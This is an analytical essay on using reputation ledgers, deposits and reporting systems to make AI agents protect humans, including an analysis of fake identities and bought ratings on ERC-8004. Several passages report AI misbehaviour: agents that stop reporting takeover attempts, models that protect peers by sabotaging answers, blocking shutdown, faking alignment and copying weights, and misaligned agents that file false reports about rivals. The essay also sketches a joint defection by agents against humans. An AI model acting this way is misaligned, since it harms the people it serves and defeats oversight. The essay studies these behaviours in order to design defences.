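Historians disagree about whether the coalition existed. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, argue that none of the cases cited as evidence shows a coalition at work, and that the traders used the courts to enforce agreements with their agents. They accept that some traders formed a network of trusted associates, which helped with enforcement. Greif rejected their criticism in *The Maghribi traders*. The calculation about wages is sound whichever side is right about the eleventh century, but the case is weak evidence that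 a boycott can replace courts.

### Gains larger than good standing

An agent can lose its good standing only once, so shunning cannot deter a violation that brings in more than standing is worth. In the example, standing is worth 17.9. If a single theft from humans brings in 100, mutual aid would have to last about 112 periods on average, instead of 20, for standing to be worth as much. An agent that expects its owner to replace it soon has less to lose. If it expects five more periods on average, its standing is worth only 4.5. Some agents would probably notice this, since some language models stopped helping when they knew when the game would end.

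A large gain may also make good standing less valuable. An agent that takes control of a data centre, for example, no longer needs to borrow computing time from others. The worst violations are likely to be of this kind, since an agent that doesn't need other agents is also hard for humans to stop.

An operator can increase an agent's loss from harming humans by requiring a deposit, which the agent then forfeits. The deposit would have to be at least 82 to deter a theft of 100, and somebody other than the agents would have to hold it. The alternative is to limit how much a single agent can gain, for instance by restricting its access to money and equipment.

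Hendrycks describes a related weakness of all external incentives. He compares an agent instructed never to break the law with one instructed not to get caught breaking it, and expects the second to do better because it has more options. A reputation system rewards both equally until the second is caught. Hendrycks proposes adding an artificial conscience, a separate module that assesses an agent's possible actions and removes the immoral ones. Such a module would work even when nobody is watching, though he warns that competition would pressure developers and agents to bypass it.

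### Defecting together

The stability condition shows only that a lone violator does badly. Many agents could stop protecting humans at the same time and go on helping each other. Suppose violators help only violators, while Shunners help only Shunners. If mutual aid is worth 17.9 times the share of the population that an agent can deal with, the payoffs are:

| Share of agents that violate the norm | Violator | Shunner |
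|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 9.3 |
| 36% | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 10.7 | 2.2 |
| 100% | 17.9 | – |

Once slightly more than 36 per cent of agents have defected, each of the others does better by joining them. Every agent then ends up with 17.9, which is 5 more than under the norm. If the agents had received the benefit themselves, their payoff would have fallen from 22.9 to 17.9, and agents capable of planning together would have had a reason not to defect. Because the benefit goes to humans instead, only humans lose when all the agents defect, so agents that can plan together have a reason to do it.

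Considering this danger, the economist Robin Hanson holds that it matters more for humans and AIs to live under the same law than to share the same values. *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* applies a similar idea to uploads, which are human minds running as software. Hanson recommends integrating them into society as fully as possible, so that they lend and sell to each other through the same institutions they use with ordinary humans. He concedes that everyone outside a small group could agree to break the law and exterminate or enslave that group. But he points out that we could do this to retirees today and don't.

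Part of the reason may be kindness, which AI agents might lack. But even without it, anyone who recruits for such a plot risks being exposed before enough others have joined, and those who join set a precedent that could later be used against them.

Both reasons may be weaker among AI agents. Thousands of agents that run on the same model could reach the same conclusion at the same time without recruiting anybody. And because the line between humans and AI agents is clear, an agent could help to exclude humans without much fear of being next. Using the same institutions for everyone, as Hanson advises, would blur that line. For example, a ledger could record harm to humans and harm to agents under a single rule, with the same evidence and penalties. But software is easy to edit, and agents that controlled the ledger could delete the part about humans and keep the rest.

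### Whether humans have anything to offer

Hendrycks doubts that reciprocity will protect humans. He argues that an agent helps others because it expects something in return, so AIs will cooperate with humans only as long as humans are useful to them. AIs may well develop reciprocity among themselves, but humans would be "left out in the cold". He compares humans to ravens, with which people rarely cooperate.

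The shunning model answers part of this objection, since an agent can have a reason to protect humans even if they give it nothing. But agents that gain nothing from protecting humans still have no reason to introduce the norm, defend it against a rival ledger or resist a joint defection. Repayment by humans would help with all three problems, though it is not needed to keep a single agent from violating the norm.

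For now, agents depend on humans, who own them, pay for their work and decide which ones to keep running. An agent that harms a person may be harming another agent's owner, which gives that other agent a stake in a norm that protects humans. This dependence is probably the best argument for introducing the norm early, while humans can still set the rules and the agents' owners still benefit from it.

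Some proposals would prolong the dependence. In the AXRP interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib considers AI systems that pursue goals only partly matching what humans want. He proposes letting such systems make contracts, own property and sue, so that both sides have more to gain from continued trade than from conflict. Humans could then also withhold their business from violators. Hendrycks advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit our ability to influence which AIs spread.

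Hendrycks nevertheless supports a form of enforcement by AIs. He proposes an "AI Leviathan", a group of AIs that cooperate, with human help, to stop any one of them from exploiting or dominating others. He thinks this may be the best defence against a single selfish AI. It works only if no agent is stronger than all the others combined, and it would be catastrophic if the group turned against humans. To prevent that, he suggests designing AIs so that they can't function properly unless humans are doing well. He expects such a design to last for a while at best, since AIs that manage without humans would be more efficient.

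His Leviathan would use force, while a protection norm only withholds help, but both depend on most agents staying loyal to humans. The norm can restrain a disloyal minority, but it doesn't seem able to restrain a disloyal majority.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* raises a different objection to Hanson. It agrees that AIs don't need to share human tastes, but argues that AIs which wanted humans to get what they want would be far better than AIs which merely trade with them. It compares what people gain from trading with the world economy to what they would gain if the world economy wanted above all to please them. The argument also applies to a protection norm, because an agent that cares about people protects them whether or not its standing is at stake, and would be a reliable member of the majority on which the norm depends.

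### Who reports the harm

All of this assumes that the ledger records violations. If it records each one with probability d, an agent that saves 5 by neglecting its duty loses an average of 17.9 × d. The agent gains from neglect unless d is more than about 28 per cent.

An agent harmed by another agent in a trade can report it, but if the victim is a human without access to the ledger, the harm may go unreported. An operator therefore has to let humans file reports and has to treat those reports as evidence on the same terms as reports from agents. People also need a way to find out which agent harmed them, which requires agents to identify themselves and keep logs. Even then, victims won't report harms they don't notice, such as a small overcharge spread across a million customers.

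Other agents are often the only witnesses. Recent evidence suggests that they will refuse to take part in harm more readily than they will report it. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a language model to work in organisations, with one copy acting as chief executive and up to eight others as specialists. The training rewarded all of them for the organisation's joint result. At ten points during training, the researchers put the agents into three scenarios, with 30 runs of each:

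| Scenario | Took part in the harm | Reported to humans early in training (step 50) | Reported to humans at the end (step 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can take control from a human committee | No agent | 100% of runs | At most 7% of runs |
| Engineers are asked to sign a doctored safety report | At most 1% of engineers | 68% of engineers | 53% of engineers |
| Other agents press them to join a cyberattack | No agent | 77% of runs | 0% of runs |

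Reporting of the doctored safety report fell to 36 per cent before recovering, and its net change over training was not significant. In the other two scenarios, reporting collapsed and stayed low. The agents still noticed the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, their reasoning mentioned alerting the evaluations team in at least 90 per cent of runs until the final test, when this fell to 70 per cent.

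An agent that refuses to do harm but leaves reporting to others is a second-order free rider. In Suzuki and Kimura's model, such agents take over when reporting brings the reporter nothing. Zarov and colleagues suspect a similar cause, that training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the organisation, but they did not test this explanation or train the same model alone for comparison. Their model is also much less capable than frontier models. They mention related work in which single agents reported wrongdoing less often when tasks were complex or other options were available, so organisations may not be the whole cause.

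Zarov and colleagues based their scenarios on an incident that happened outside a planned test. In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other coordinated through an improvised message board, and none of them alerted a human.

Agents may also shield one another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model in its tests, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to protect another model without being asked. The models deliberately put errors into their answers, changed system settings to prevent a shutdown, pretended to be aligned and copied model weights to another location. The researchers told Fortune (2026) that the models may have picked up a protective instinct from human data, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity".

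These tests suggest that agents would hesitate to report a violator if they expected humans to respond by shutting it down. They don't show that agents would refuse to shun one, since withholding help is much milder than a shutdown. A ledger that first lowers a violator's standing, and lets it recover by behaving well, might therefore receive more reports than a system in which every report leads to a shutdown. Nobody seems to have tested this.

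*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that artificial agents should be able to blow the whistle. It quotes a definition of whistleblowing as voluntary disclosure, by someone with privileged access, to an outside body that could correct the problem. A protection norm could go further by making reporting a duty, so that an agent that sees harm and stays silent also loses standing. Someone would then have to detect silence, which brings back the problem of monitoring the observers. Logs of what each agent saw would make silence fairly easy to detect, provided the agents cannot edit them.

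The operator could also pay for reports. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a pool of money that pays an agent a bounty for flagging another agent's suspicious behaviour if an overseer confirms the report. On average, the bounty has to make up for what the reporter loses. If reporting a partner ends a business relationship worth 5, and the overseer confirms half of accurate reports, the bounty must be more than 10.

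It may be cheaper to employ agents that have no business relationships to lose. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* also proposes "shadow agents", which observe the other agents' messages and prices without competing with them and earn rewards only for detecting collusion. Even imperfect signals from shadow agents can deter misconduct by raising the perceived risk of detection. To enforce a norm of protecting humans, they would have to look for harm to humans instead of collusion. They should also run on a different model from the agents they watch, in case models are more inclined to protect agents that run on the same model.

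## Protecting the ledger from fake identities and bought ratings

An agent that loses good standing for harming humans can abandon its name and register again under a new one. If newcomers start in good standing, as they do in the shunning model, a violator loses at most what it must give up to get a new identity, even if others refuse to help the old one forever. Good standing in that model is worth 17.9, which is enough to enforce a duty that reduces an agent's payoff by 5. But if getting a new identity reduces the payoff by only 0.05, an agent that neglects the duty and registers again comes out 4.95 ahead.

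An agent can also keep its name and improve its standing with praise from identities it secretly controls or reviewers it pays. Making identities more expensive discourages both kinds of fraud but also makes entry harder for honest newcomers.

### The price of cheap names

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how much cooperation is possible when players can freely change their names. In their model, random pairs from a large population play a prisoner's dilemma each round. Both players gain 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they both defect, while a lone defector gains 2 and the partner loses 1. Some players leave after each round and new ones replace them. Everyone can look up the past moves made under any name, but they can't tell a player who takes a new name from a real newcomer.

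When names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation by defecting against anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. If players can change names freely, an offender can escape this punishment by returning as a newcomer. The players could remove the temptation to break the rules by all agreeing to defect for good after a single offence, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everybody.

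Alternatively, newcomers can "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who are allowed to defect against them some of the time. An offender who takes a new name has to go through this again, which cancels the gain from the offence. Each of these defections lowers the newcomer's payoff by 2 and raises the established player's by only 1, so the group loses 1. The dues lower the average payoff by about 2.6 per cent if players stay for 20 rounds on average, and by about 11 per cent if they stay for five, because more of the population is new at any time. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does noticeably better in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes.

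A ledger that uses one of the leading eight rules could penalize newcomers by starting them in bad standing, so that a new name would be worth no more than an old one in bad standing. In the running example, a newcomer is refused help once on average before having a chance to give any. The newcomer misses a benefit of 2, and the donor who refuses saves 1.

An entry fee avoids this waste because somebody else receives the money, but one fee rarely suits everyone. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, players stay for ten rounds on average and can earn about 10 in total, and money means a hundred times less to the rich players than to the poor ones. Defecting earns 1 extra, so the fee must exceed 100 to stop a rich player from defecting and registering again, but no poor player would pay more than 10 to join.

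### Sybil identities

Starting newcomers in bad standing also has a loophole, because a newcomer could claim to have helped another identity with the same owner. Computer scientists use the term "Sybil identities" for identities that one party secretly controls. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that members of an open network cannot reliably detect them without a central authority that confirms each identity belongs to a different party.

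Two computers can prove they are separate only by doing something that one could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time a single machine needs for one. But a participant with 50 times the computing power of the weakest member can pass as 50 members. Everyone also has to take the test at the same time, or one machine can pass it repeatedly under different names.

Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. If a newcomer needs five members to vouch for it, five colluding members can admit as many fake identities as they like. And if 100 honest members test newcomers at different times, even one weak machine can pass as 20 members by getting five different testers to vouch for each identity. Douceur concludes that the conditions for reliable detection are unrealistic in large systems. They seem even less realistic for AI agents, since anyone can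 rent computing power and start more copies.

Better scoring can make up for only part of this. A scoring rule is sybilproof if nobody can gain from fake identities, and symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, whoever gave them. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric rule is sybilproof but some asymmetric ones are, as Prost (2026) summarises in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*. An attacker could reproduce the whole pattern of ratings among fake identities, and a symmetric rule would have to score the copy of the best-rated agent as highly as the original. An asymmetric rule starts from particular agents, for instance by counting a rating only to the extent that the agent consulting the ledger already trusts the reviewer. Fake identities then gain nothing by praising one another unless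 somebody outside the group trusts one of them.

Traupman, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, says a system can be sybilproof only if reputations are fully personalised. But personalised scores would again let agents disagree about which refusals were justified, which a shared record prevents. A ledger could keep a single set of scores by measuring trust from a few agreed starting agents, but whoever chose those agents would be the kind of central authority Douceur thought necessary.

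### ERC-8004, an open ledger for AI agents

Developers have nevertheless built a ledger for AI agents that anyone can join without permission. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a standard for registering and rating agents on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together so that no single operator controls it. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, and on two others, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. The standard describes three registries:

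- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file about its services. The holder of an identity can transfer it to somebody else.
- The Reputation Registry stores ratings. Anyone except the agent's own owner or operator can submit one, which consists of a number and labels for what it measures. There is no official score. Users choose which reviewers to include and receive the average.
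- The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by validators who repeat the task and have a deposit at stake.

De Rossi and colleagues want security to increase with the value at risk, so that a medical diagnosis has more protection than a pizza order. But in May 2026 the Validation Registry was not yet running on any of the three blockchains, so agents had only the ratings to rely on.

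Transferable identities let people buy a good reputation they haven't earned, but they may also encourage cooperation. Friedman and Resnick mention a model by Tadelis in which players who can sell their names keep cooperating until they leave, because a good name is still worth money on the last day.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, along with the linked files, transaction fees and related payments:

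| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
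| Median cost of moving a score past 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations are placeholders. More than half of those on Ethereum and over a third on Base don't link to a file, and one template description accounts for 49,187 agents, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain. Even the low shares in the second row may be too high, because Xiong and colleagues counted the services that agents declared in their files, whether or not those services worked.

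The ratings would be hard to use even if every reviewer were honest. Some reviewers gave marks out of 5, some gave marks out of 100, and others entered yes-or-no answers or an agent's revenue in dollars. The registry averages these numbers and hardly limits their size, so one extreme entry can outweigh many ordinary ones. The most-rated agent averaged 99.9 over 1,552 ratings, and a single entry could have brought that average down to 0.

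A maximum of 100 would rule out such extremes, but most agents have so few ratings that one more top rating would lift the median agent past 90. The last row of the table gives the cost of adding that rating, which is the transaction fee. On Base, the median agent with traceable income had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of shifting a score.

Few reviewers showed that they had dealt with the agent they rated. At least 98.7 per cent of ratings on each blockchain included no payment record or reference to a task. Xiong and colleagues also searched the payments on Base and found that only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had ever made the type of payment that agents there usually accept.

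### How the study identified coordinated reviewers

Someone has to send a new blockchain account a little money for fees. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account back to its first source of funds and flagged reviewers who shared a source, even if they were active on different blockchains.

This method can flag innocent people. Customers who withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange share a source of funds without knowing one another, and so do users of a platform that pays newcomers' first fees. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) but don't mention excluding exchanges.

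The method also misses groups of accounts funded from separate sources or through a smart contract. Using a separate search, the researchers found an operator on Base who had funded 80 accounts through a contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts were never used again.

The largest flagged groups behaved in ways that are hard to explain by chance. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with a common source wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the total there. They rated only 312 agents, and 73 per cent of their scores were exactly 70, a pattern unlikely among unrelated customers of an exchange.

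Coordinated ratings sometimes lowered an agent's score, though. Xiong and colleagues looked at agents that had both flagged and unflagged ratings. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points, and by 16 among agents that offered a service. On BNB Smart Chain they lowered it by 9, and on Base they made almost no difference. Some of the accounts behind the flagged ratings may belong to automated rating services that nobody paid for praise. Xiong and colleagues did not examine whether anyone lost money by relying on the scores.

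Even if the method overcounts, a ledger in this condition could not enforce a protection norm. Most rated agents on two of the three blockchains have no reliable reputation to lose. A violator could spend a few cents on praise for itself to outweigh complaints, and a similar amount on a bad rating for an honest competitor.

### Making ratings and identities more expensive

Xiong and colleagues recommend scoring agents by the median rating instead of the mean and limiting how many times each reviewer counts. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. Fake ratings have to make up about half of the total to control a median, but that is a weak defence while ratings are almost free. At the median fee on Base, matching the 1,552 ratings of the most-rated agent would cost about $4.

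Another option is to combine several measures of reputation. Prost proposes ranking accounts by their weakest measure, so that inflating one measure brings no benefit if another stays low. In his simulations, networks of fake identities lost rank once they used the tactic on more than a small scale. However, the ranks of honest accounts also tracked the quality of their work less closely.

The most obvious way to make ratings cost money is to accept them only from paying customers. ERC-8004 has an optional field for proof of payment, but nobody verifies it. On Base, 92.6 per cent of the ratings with a declared proof came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings without evidence. A useful rule would require the ledger to confirm that the reviewer had paid the agent before rating it. An agent could still pay itself through a fake customer, and would lose only the money it couldn't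 recover. If a marketplace kept 5 per cent of each sale, a fake purchase of $10 would cost 50 cents. Xiong and colleagues suggest giving more weight to ratings from reviewers who have paid more, so that greater influence costs more.

Requiring proof of payment has a serious drawback for a protection norm, because the people an agent harms are often not its customers. A ledger that accepted ratings only from customers would exclude these victims, while satisfied customers might praise an agent for work that hurt somebody else. It would make more sense to require proof of payment for praise and other evidence for reports of harm.

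Unlike an entry fee, a deposit goes back to an agent that behaves well, so the agent loses only the use of the money in the meantime. Forfeiting a deposit of 5 each time would cancel an agent's gain from neglecting a duty that costs 5 and then registering again. If only half of all violations came to light, the deposit would have to be 10. But somebody has to decide who forfeits a deposit, so Friedman and Resnick saw an advantage in plain entry fees on the internet, where people often distrust central authorities. In the online discussion of *ERC-8004*, one contributor defended leaving deposits out of the standard, arguing that a single scheme would not suit the many uses of AI agents.

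Penalties also need to follow an agent from one ledger to another. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and the agents' scores on the two were practically unrelated (a correlation of 0.05). *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes linking an agent's identities across blockchains. Penalties would stay with the main identity even if the agent cut the link to the blockchain where it had misbehaved, while good ratings would count only as long as the link existed. This would prevent an agent from escaping penalties by cutting a link, but not from starting again with a new identity.

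Verified identity addresses that problem directly. Friedman and Resnick propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, with an intermediary giving each person at most one per marketplace or forum. Users treat every other name with suspicion. Newcomers with such an identifier no longer have to accept worse treatment while they build a reputation, since everyone knows they are really new.

The intermediary doesn't need to learn which identifier belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick explain the procedure by analogy with a letter and carbon paper. The applicant writes her new name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that she has not applied before and then signs the envelope too, and the carbon paper copies this signature onto the letter. The applicant can then show the letter to other users as proof.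 Standard encryption techniques do the same electronically.

Giving each AI agent one identifier would offer little protection, because an owner can start a thousand agents, often for good reasons. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend limiting influence per owner instead of per account. If all of an owner's agents also shared one standing, the owner could not escape a bad standing by starting a new agent. But one wrong verdict would cut off all the owner's agents, and a determined owner could still run agents through other people or new companies.

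### Capping the loss with AgentValve

Verified ownership seems the best basis for a protection norm, since it is the only one of these remedies that makes lost standing hard to replace at any price. But it requires an authority that can check who owns what, which open markets lack, and these markets are growing quickly. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October 2026. Its system allows for some of these being fake and limits how much honest agents can lose to them.

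Each agent extends a limited amount of trust, called capacity, to agents it knows. It can pay a stranger only if a chain of these trust links leads to the stranger and every link in the chain has enough unused capacity. The agent can split a large payment between several chains. The payment reserves the capacity it uses until the payer gives feedback. If the payer is satisfied, the capacity becomes available again, and the payer's direct link to the recipient grows by the amount paid. If the payer complains, that capacity is permanently lost.

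Zhang and colleagues illustrate the cap with two honest agents, A and C, that each have a link of capacity 10 to a dishonest agent, B. B then creates four more identities and links them to one another with capacity 1,000. Every payment from the honest agents to this group must still cross one of the two original links, so at most 20 can be at risk at any time. If A pays 6 to one of the fake identities, receives nothing and complains, those 6 units of capacity disappear, and the whole group can take at most 14 more.

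Zhang and colleagues compared this with spending limits based on the number or total value of an agent's good ratings. They set these limits so that one fake identity could put the same amount at risk as under AgentValve. For a cap of 20, their results correspond to these amounts:

| Fake identities | At risk with limits based on ratings | At risk with AgentValve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 20 |
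| 10,000 | 200,000 | 20 |

The cap limits the amount at risk at one time, but total losses can be larger. If B first does honest work worth 10 for A, the link from A to B grows to 20 and the cap to 30. The cap also protects A poorly when faults in the work are slow to appear, because if A doesn't notice a fraud before the feedback deadline, the system frees the capacity and B can take the same amount again.

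Dishonest buyers can also use up honest agents' capacity by complaining about good work. The system limits this damage in proportion to what the buyers have paid honest agents. If chains have at most six links, buyers can destroy no more than five units of capacity between honest agents for each unit they have paid.

Honest newcomers bear much of the burden of the cap. Nobody has a link to a new provider, so nobody can pay it. To get started, the provider pays a non-refundable fee and receives the same amount of capacity from one of several trusted agents chosen when the system was set up. A provider that wants to accept orders of up to 10 pays 10. If a fifth of each order is profit, it has to complete five orders of that size to break even. This is a cash version of Friedman and Resnick's dues, and it excludes newcomers who can't raise the money. Even those who can may have to wait, since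 each trusted agent has a limited budget for new links. New buyers pay no fee, but their first payment has to go to a provider that a trusted agent already has a link to.

Established agents also lose business while the network is sparse. Zhang and colleagues tried 100 payments in a network of 1,055 accounts they had reconstructed from Ethereum transactions. Only 50 went through, even when they allowed chains of ten links and split payments between up to eight chains. For another 44, the network lacked the capacity by any route. In a simulated network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, all 100 payments succeeded under the same limits. So a cap of this kind is most restrictive in a young market, when most agents are newcomers.

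AgentValve also depends on authority to some extent, because somebody has to choose the trusted agents and the guarantee assumes that they are honest. Its links are specific to each agent, so one agent may be able to pay a provider that another cannot. A related Ethereum standard similarly lets an agent declare that it will not rely on a particular other agent, even if others vouch for it. This is a form of shunning, but it applies only to the declaring agent's own decisions.

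AgentValve's main limitation for a protection norm is that it protects only those who pay. An agent that defrauds the public may still do excellent work for its customers, and each satisfied customer then gives it more capacity. An operator could change this by also reducing an agent's capacity when reports of harm are confirmed, although Zhang and colleagues don't propose it.

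## Protecting the ledger from false reports

An agent with a single verified identity and no bought ratings can still lie about a competitor and deprive it of its good standing. The operator can't respond by ignoring accusations, because a protection norm works only if violations become known.

### When lies spread

Nakamaru and Kawata (2004), in *Evolution of rumours that discriminate lying defectors*, simulated 39 strategies in a population where random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each strategy determines how a player acts, which rumours it starts and which it passes on. The liars defect and claim to be cooperative. Cooperators who warn others about defectors can keep the liars out, even if the same two players seldom meet twice. But the liars take over if true warnings rarely arrive and false rumours spread quickly. Cooperators can prevent this by passing on rumours only from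 players who have cooperated with them, but not by relying on personal experience alone.

*A model for gossip-mediated evolution of altruism* (2016) gives less support to filtering. Listeners who believed everybody usually did better than those who ignored untrustworthy speakers, possibly because ignoring a speaker also means missing that speaker's true warnings. More gossip favoured altruism when nobody lied, but an intermediate amount worked best when the population included liars or biased gossipers.

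Repetition can distort a reputation even if it started out accurate. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, allow for this in the gossip model described earlier by letting some opinions flip from good to bad or from bad to good as agents pass them on. If a share r of the population thinks well of an agent before the gossip, the average share afterwards is

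m + (r − m)e^(−xτ),

where x is the total rate of flips, τ the duration of the gossip, and m the fraction of that rate that goes from bad to good. Suppose good opinions turn bad three times as readily as bad ones turn good, so that m is 1/4, and suppose xτ is 0.5. A helpful agent that starts with 90 per cent approval then drops to 64 per cent, while a free rider that starts with 10 per cent rises to 16. The gap between them shrinks from 80 points to 48, and if gossip continued without new observations, it would disappear.

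Kawakatsu and colleagues found that unbiased distortion of gossip makes cooperation harder to sustain, whereas a bias towards praise makes it easier. Even a strong bias towards criticism can help under stern judging, because it brings opinions into agreement, but a bias towards criticism only does harm under simple standing. Their model assumes that everybody distorts gossip in the same way, whoever it is about, but a liar who targets competitors could do more damage.

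People don't seem to check much of what they hear. In *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, 309 people in the Netherlands recorded 5,284 instances of gossip over ten days. They overwhelmingly believed the gossip they received and changed their opinions of others accordingly.

### Who gains from a false report

Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021), in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, worked out when lying benefits the gossiper. Let Vₜ be the gossiper's stake in the person the gossip is about (the target), meaning how much the gossiper gains when the target gains 1. Let Vᵣ be the gossiper's stake in the listener. In a donation game, a listener who hears praise helps the target, who gains b while the listener gives up c. Praise therefore benefits the gossiper if

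Vₜb > Vᵣc,

and criticism benefits the gossiper if the inequality is reversed.

This condition does not depend on the target's past conduct. With b = 2 and c = 1, the gossiper should praise the target if its stake in the target is more than half its stake in the listener, and criticise the target otherwise. An agent with no stake in the listener should criticise any rival, since it gains when the rival loses. An agent that cares equally about the target and the listener should praise the target, even if the target is a free rider. The condition covers a single encounter in which the listener believes everything, so it leaves out any later penalty for lying, which a ledger has to supply.

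Real people do not always lie when they stand to gain from it. *Nasty and Noble Notes* (Dores Cruz, van der Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment in which 126 gossipers each watched one player's move in a prisoner's dilemma and decided what to tell the other player. Some gossipers received the same payoff as the player they watched, some the same as the listener, and some a payoff that depended on neither. Gossipers who shared the watched player's payoff gave more false praise, but those who shared the listener's payoff did not make more false accusations, even though the researchers had expected such accusations to benefit them. People may therefore be more willing to cover up for a partner than to accuse an innocent person.

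### Competing AI agents that can report each other

AI agents showed less restraint in Ye and Steinhardt (2026), *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*. The study put language-model agents into three simulated environments, where they competed for rewards and could report one another for breaking the rules:

- In the marketing environment, each agent advertised a product and earned votes from 64 simulated users. The rules banned deceptive claims, among other things.
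- In the chatbot environment, pairs of agents answered the same request, and five simulated users picked the better answer. The rules banned harmful content and privacy violations.
- In the fishery, agents shared a lake in which fish grew back unless the agents caught too many. The rules required sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches.

Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds. Half the agents were compliant and half were misaligned, meaning that their training or instructions inclined them to misbehave. Some of the misaligned agents had extra training on bad medical advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the three environments. Their compliant counterparts had the same amount of training on good advice and secure code. In other simulations, agents were misaligned because of a prompt that told them to win at all costs, or that suggested or demanded that they use reports as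 a weapon.

Ye and Steinhardt began with a naive rule under which a single report removes an agent, which earns nothing from then on. When the misaligned agents came from the extra training, this rule removed compliant agents nearly as fast as misaligned ones in the marketing and chatbot environments. In the fishery, it removed misaligned agents faster and kept more of the compliant ones.

The same kind of misaligned agents filed many false reports in the first two environments and mostly accurate ones in the fishery, because they benefited from different removals. In the first two environments, a competitor can take votes whether or not it follows the rules, so removing any competitor helps. In the fishery, an agent that overfishes reduces everyone's future catches, so even a misaligned agent gains by reporting it. This pattern of reports is what Wu and colleagues' condition would predict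 if an agent has a negative stake in all its rivals in the first two environments, but mainly in those that overfish in the fishery.

Ye and Steinhardt conclude that the false reports were strategic. They note that only misaligned agents wrote in their reasoning about using reports to eliminate competitors. A second model gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the behaviour was a quirk of the first. But the rate of false reports did not clearly change with the number of competitors, so the agents' strategy may have been fairly crude.

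The fishery offered no protection against agents prompted to win at all costs. They reported others so indiscriminately that most agents were gone within three rounds. A ledger therefore can't rely on accurate reports being profitable when some owners tell their agents to be ruthless.

### Scoring reporters by their record

An obvious improvement is to check reports before acting on them. Under Ye and Steinhardt's Checked rule, a small language model (the verifier) compares the target's recent actions with the rules and removes the target only if it finds a clear violation. However, liars can keep filing reports without penalty, and every report requires a check. Backfire, a stricter rule, works the same way but removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report.

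RepVote instead gives each reporter a reliability score,

(α + v)/(α + β + v + f),

where v is the number of its reports that the verifier has confirmed and f the number that it has rejected. The constants α and β determine where newcomers start. Ye and Steinhardt set them to 2 and 1, which gives newcomers a score of 2/3. When an agent files a report, its score counts towards a total for the target. The verifier examines the target once this total reaches 2/3. A single report from a newcomer is enough, but an agent with a worse record needs support from others or has to report the same target again.

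Suppose an agent files one valid report for every two false ones. After three reports, its score is (2 + 1)/(3 + 1 + 2), or 0.5. After 30, it is 12/33, or 0.36. The score gradually settles at 1/3, the share of valid reports, so two such agents can trigger a check together however often they have lied.

The operator can make false reports count more heavily. If each counts three times, f in the formula becomes 3f, and the same agent's score settles at 1/7. EscRepVote also makes the penalty grow, so that the first false report counts three times, the second six times and the third nine times. The score then falls towards zero for any agent that keeps filing some fixed share of false reports. The table compares the liar with an honest agent that gets one report in ten wrong:

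| | Every false report counts once | Every false report counts three times | Penalty escalates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar after 3 reports | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Liar after 30 reports | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Liar in the long run | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Honest agent after 30 reports | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Honest agent after 300 reports | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Honest agent in the long run | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0 |

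More careful liars can mix in enough true reports to keep their score at 2/3 or above. Out of 300 reports, they can include 100 false ones if each counts once, 42 if each counts three times, and only 9 if the penalty escalates.

### How well the rules worked

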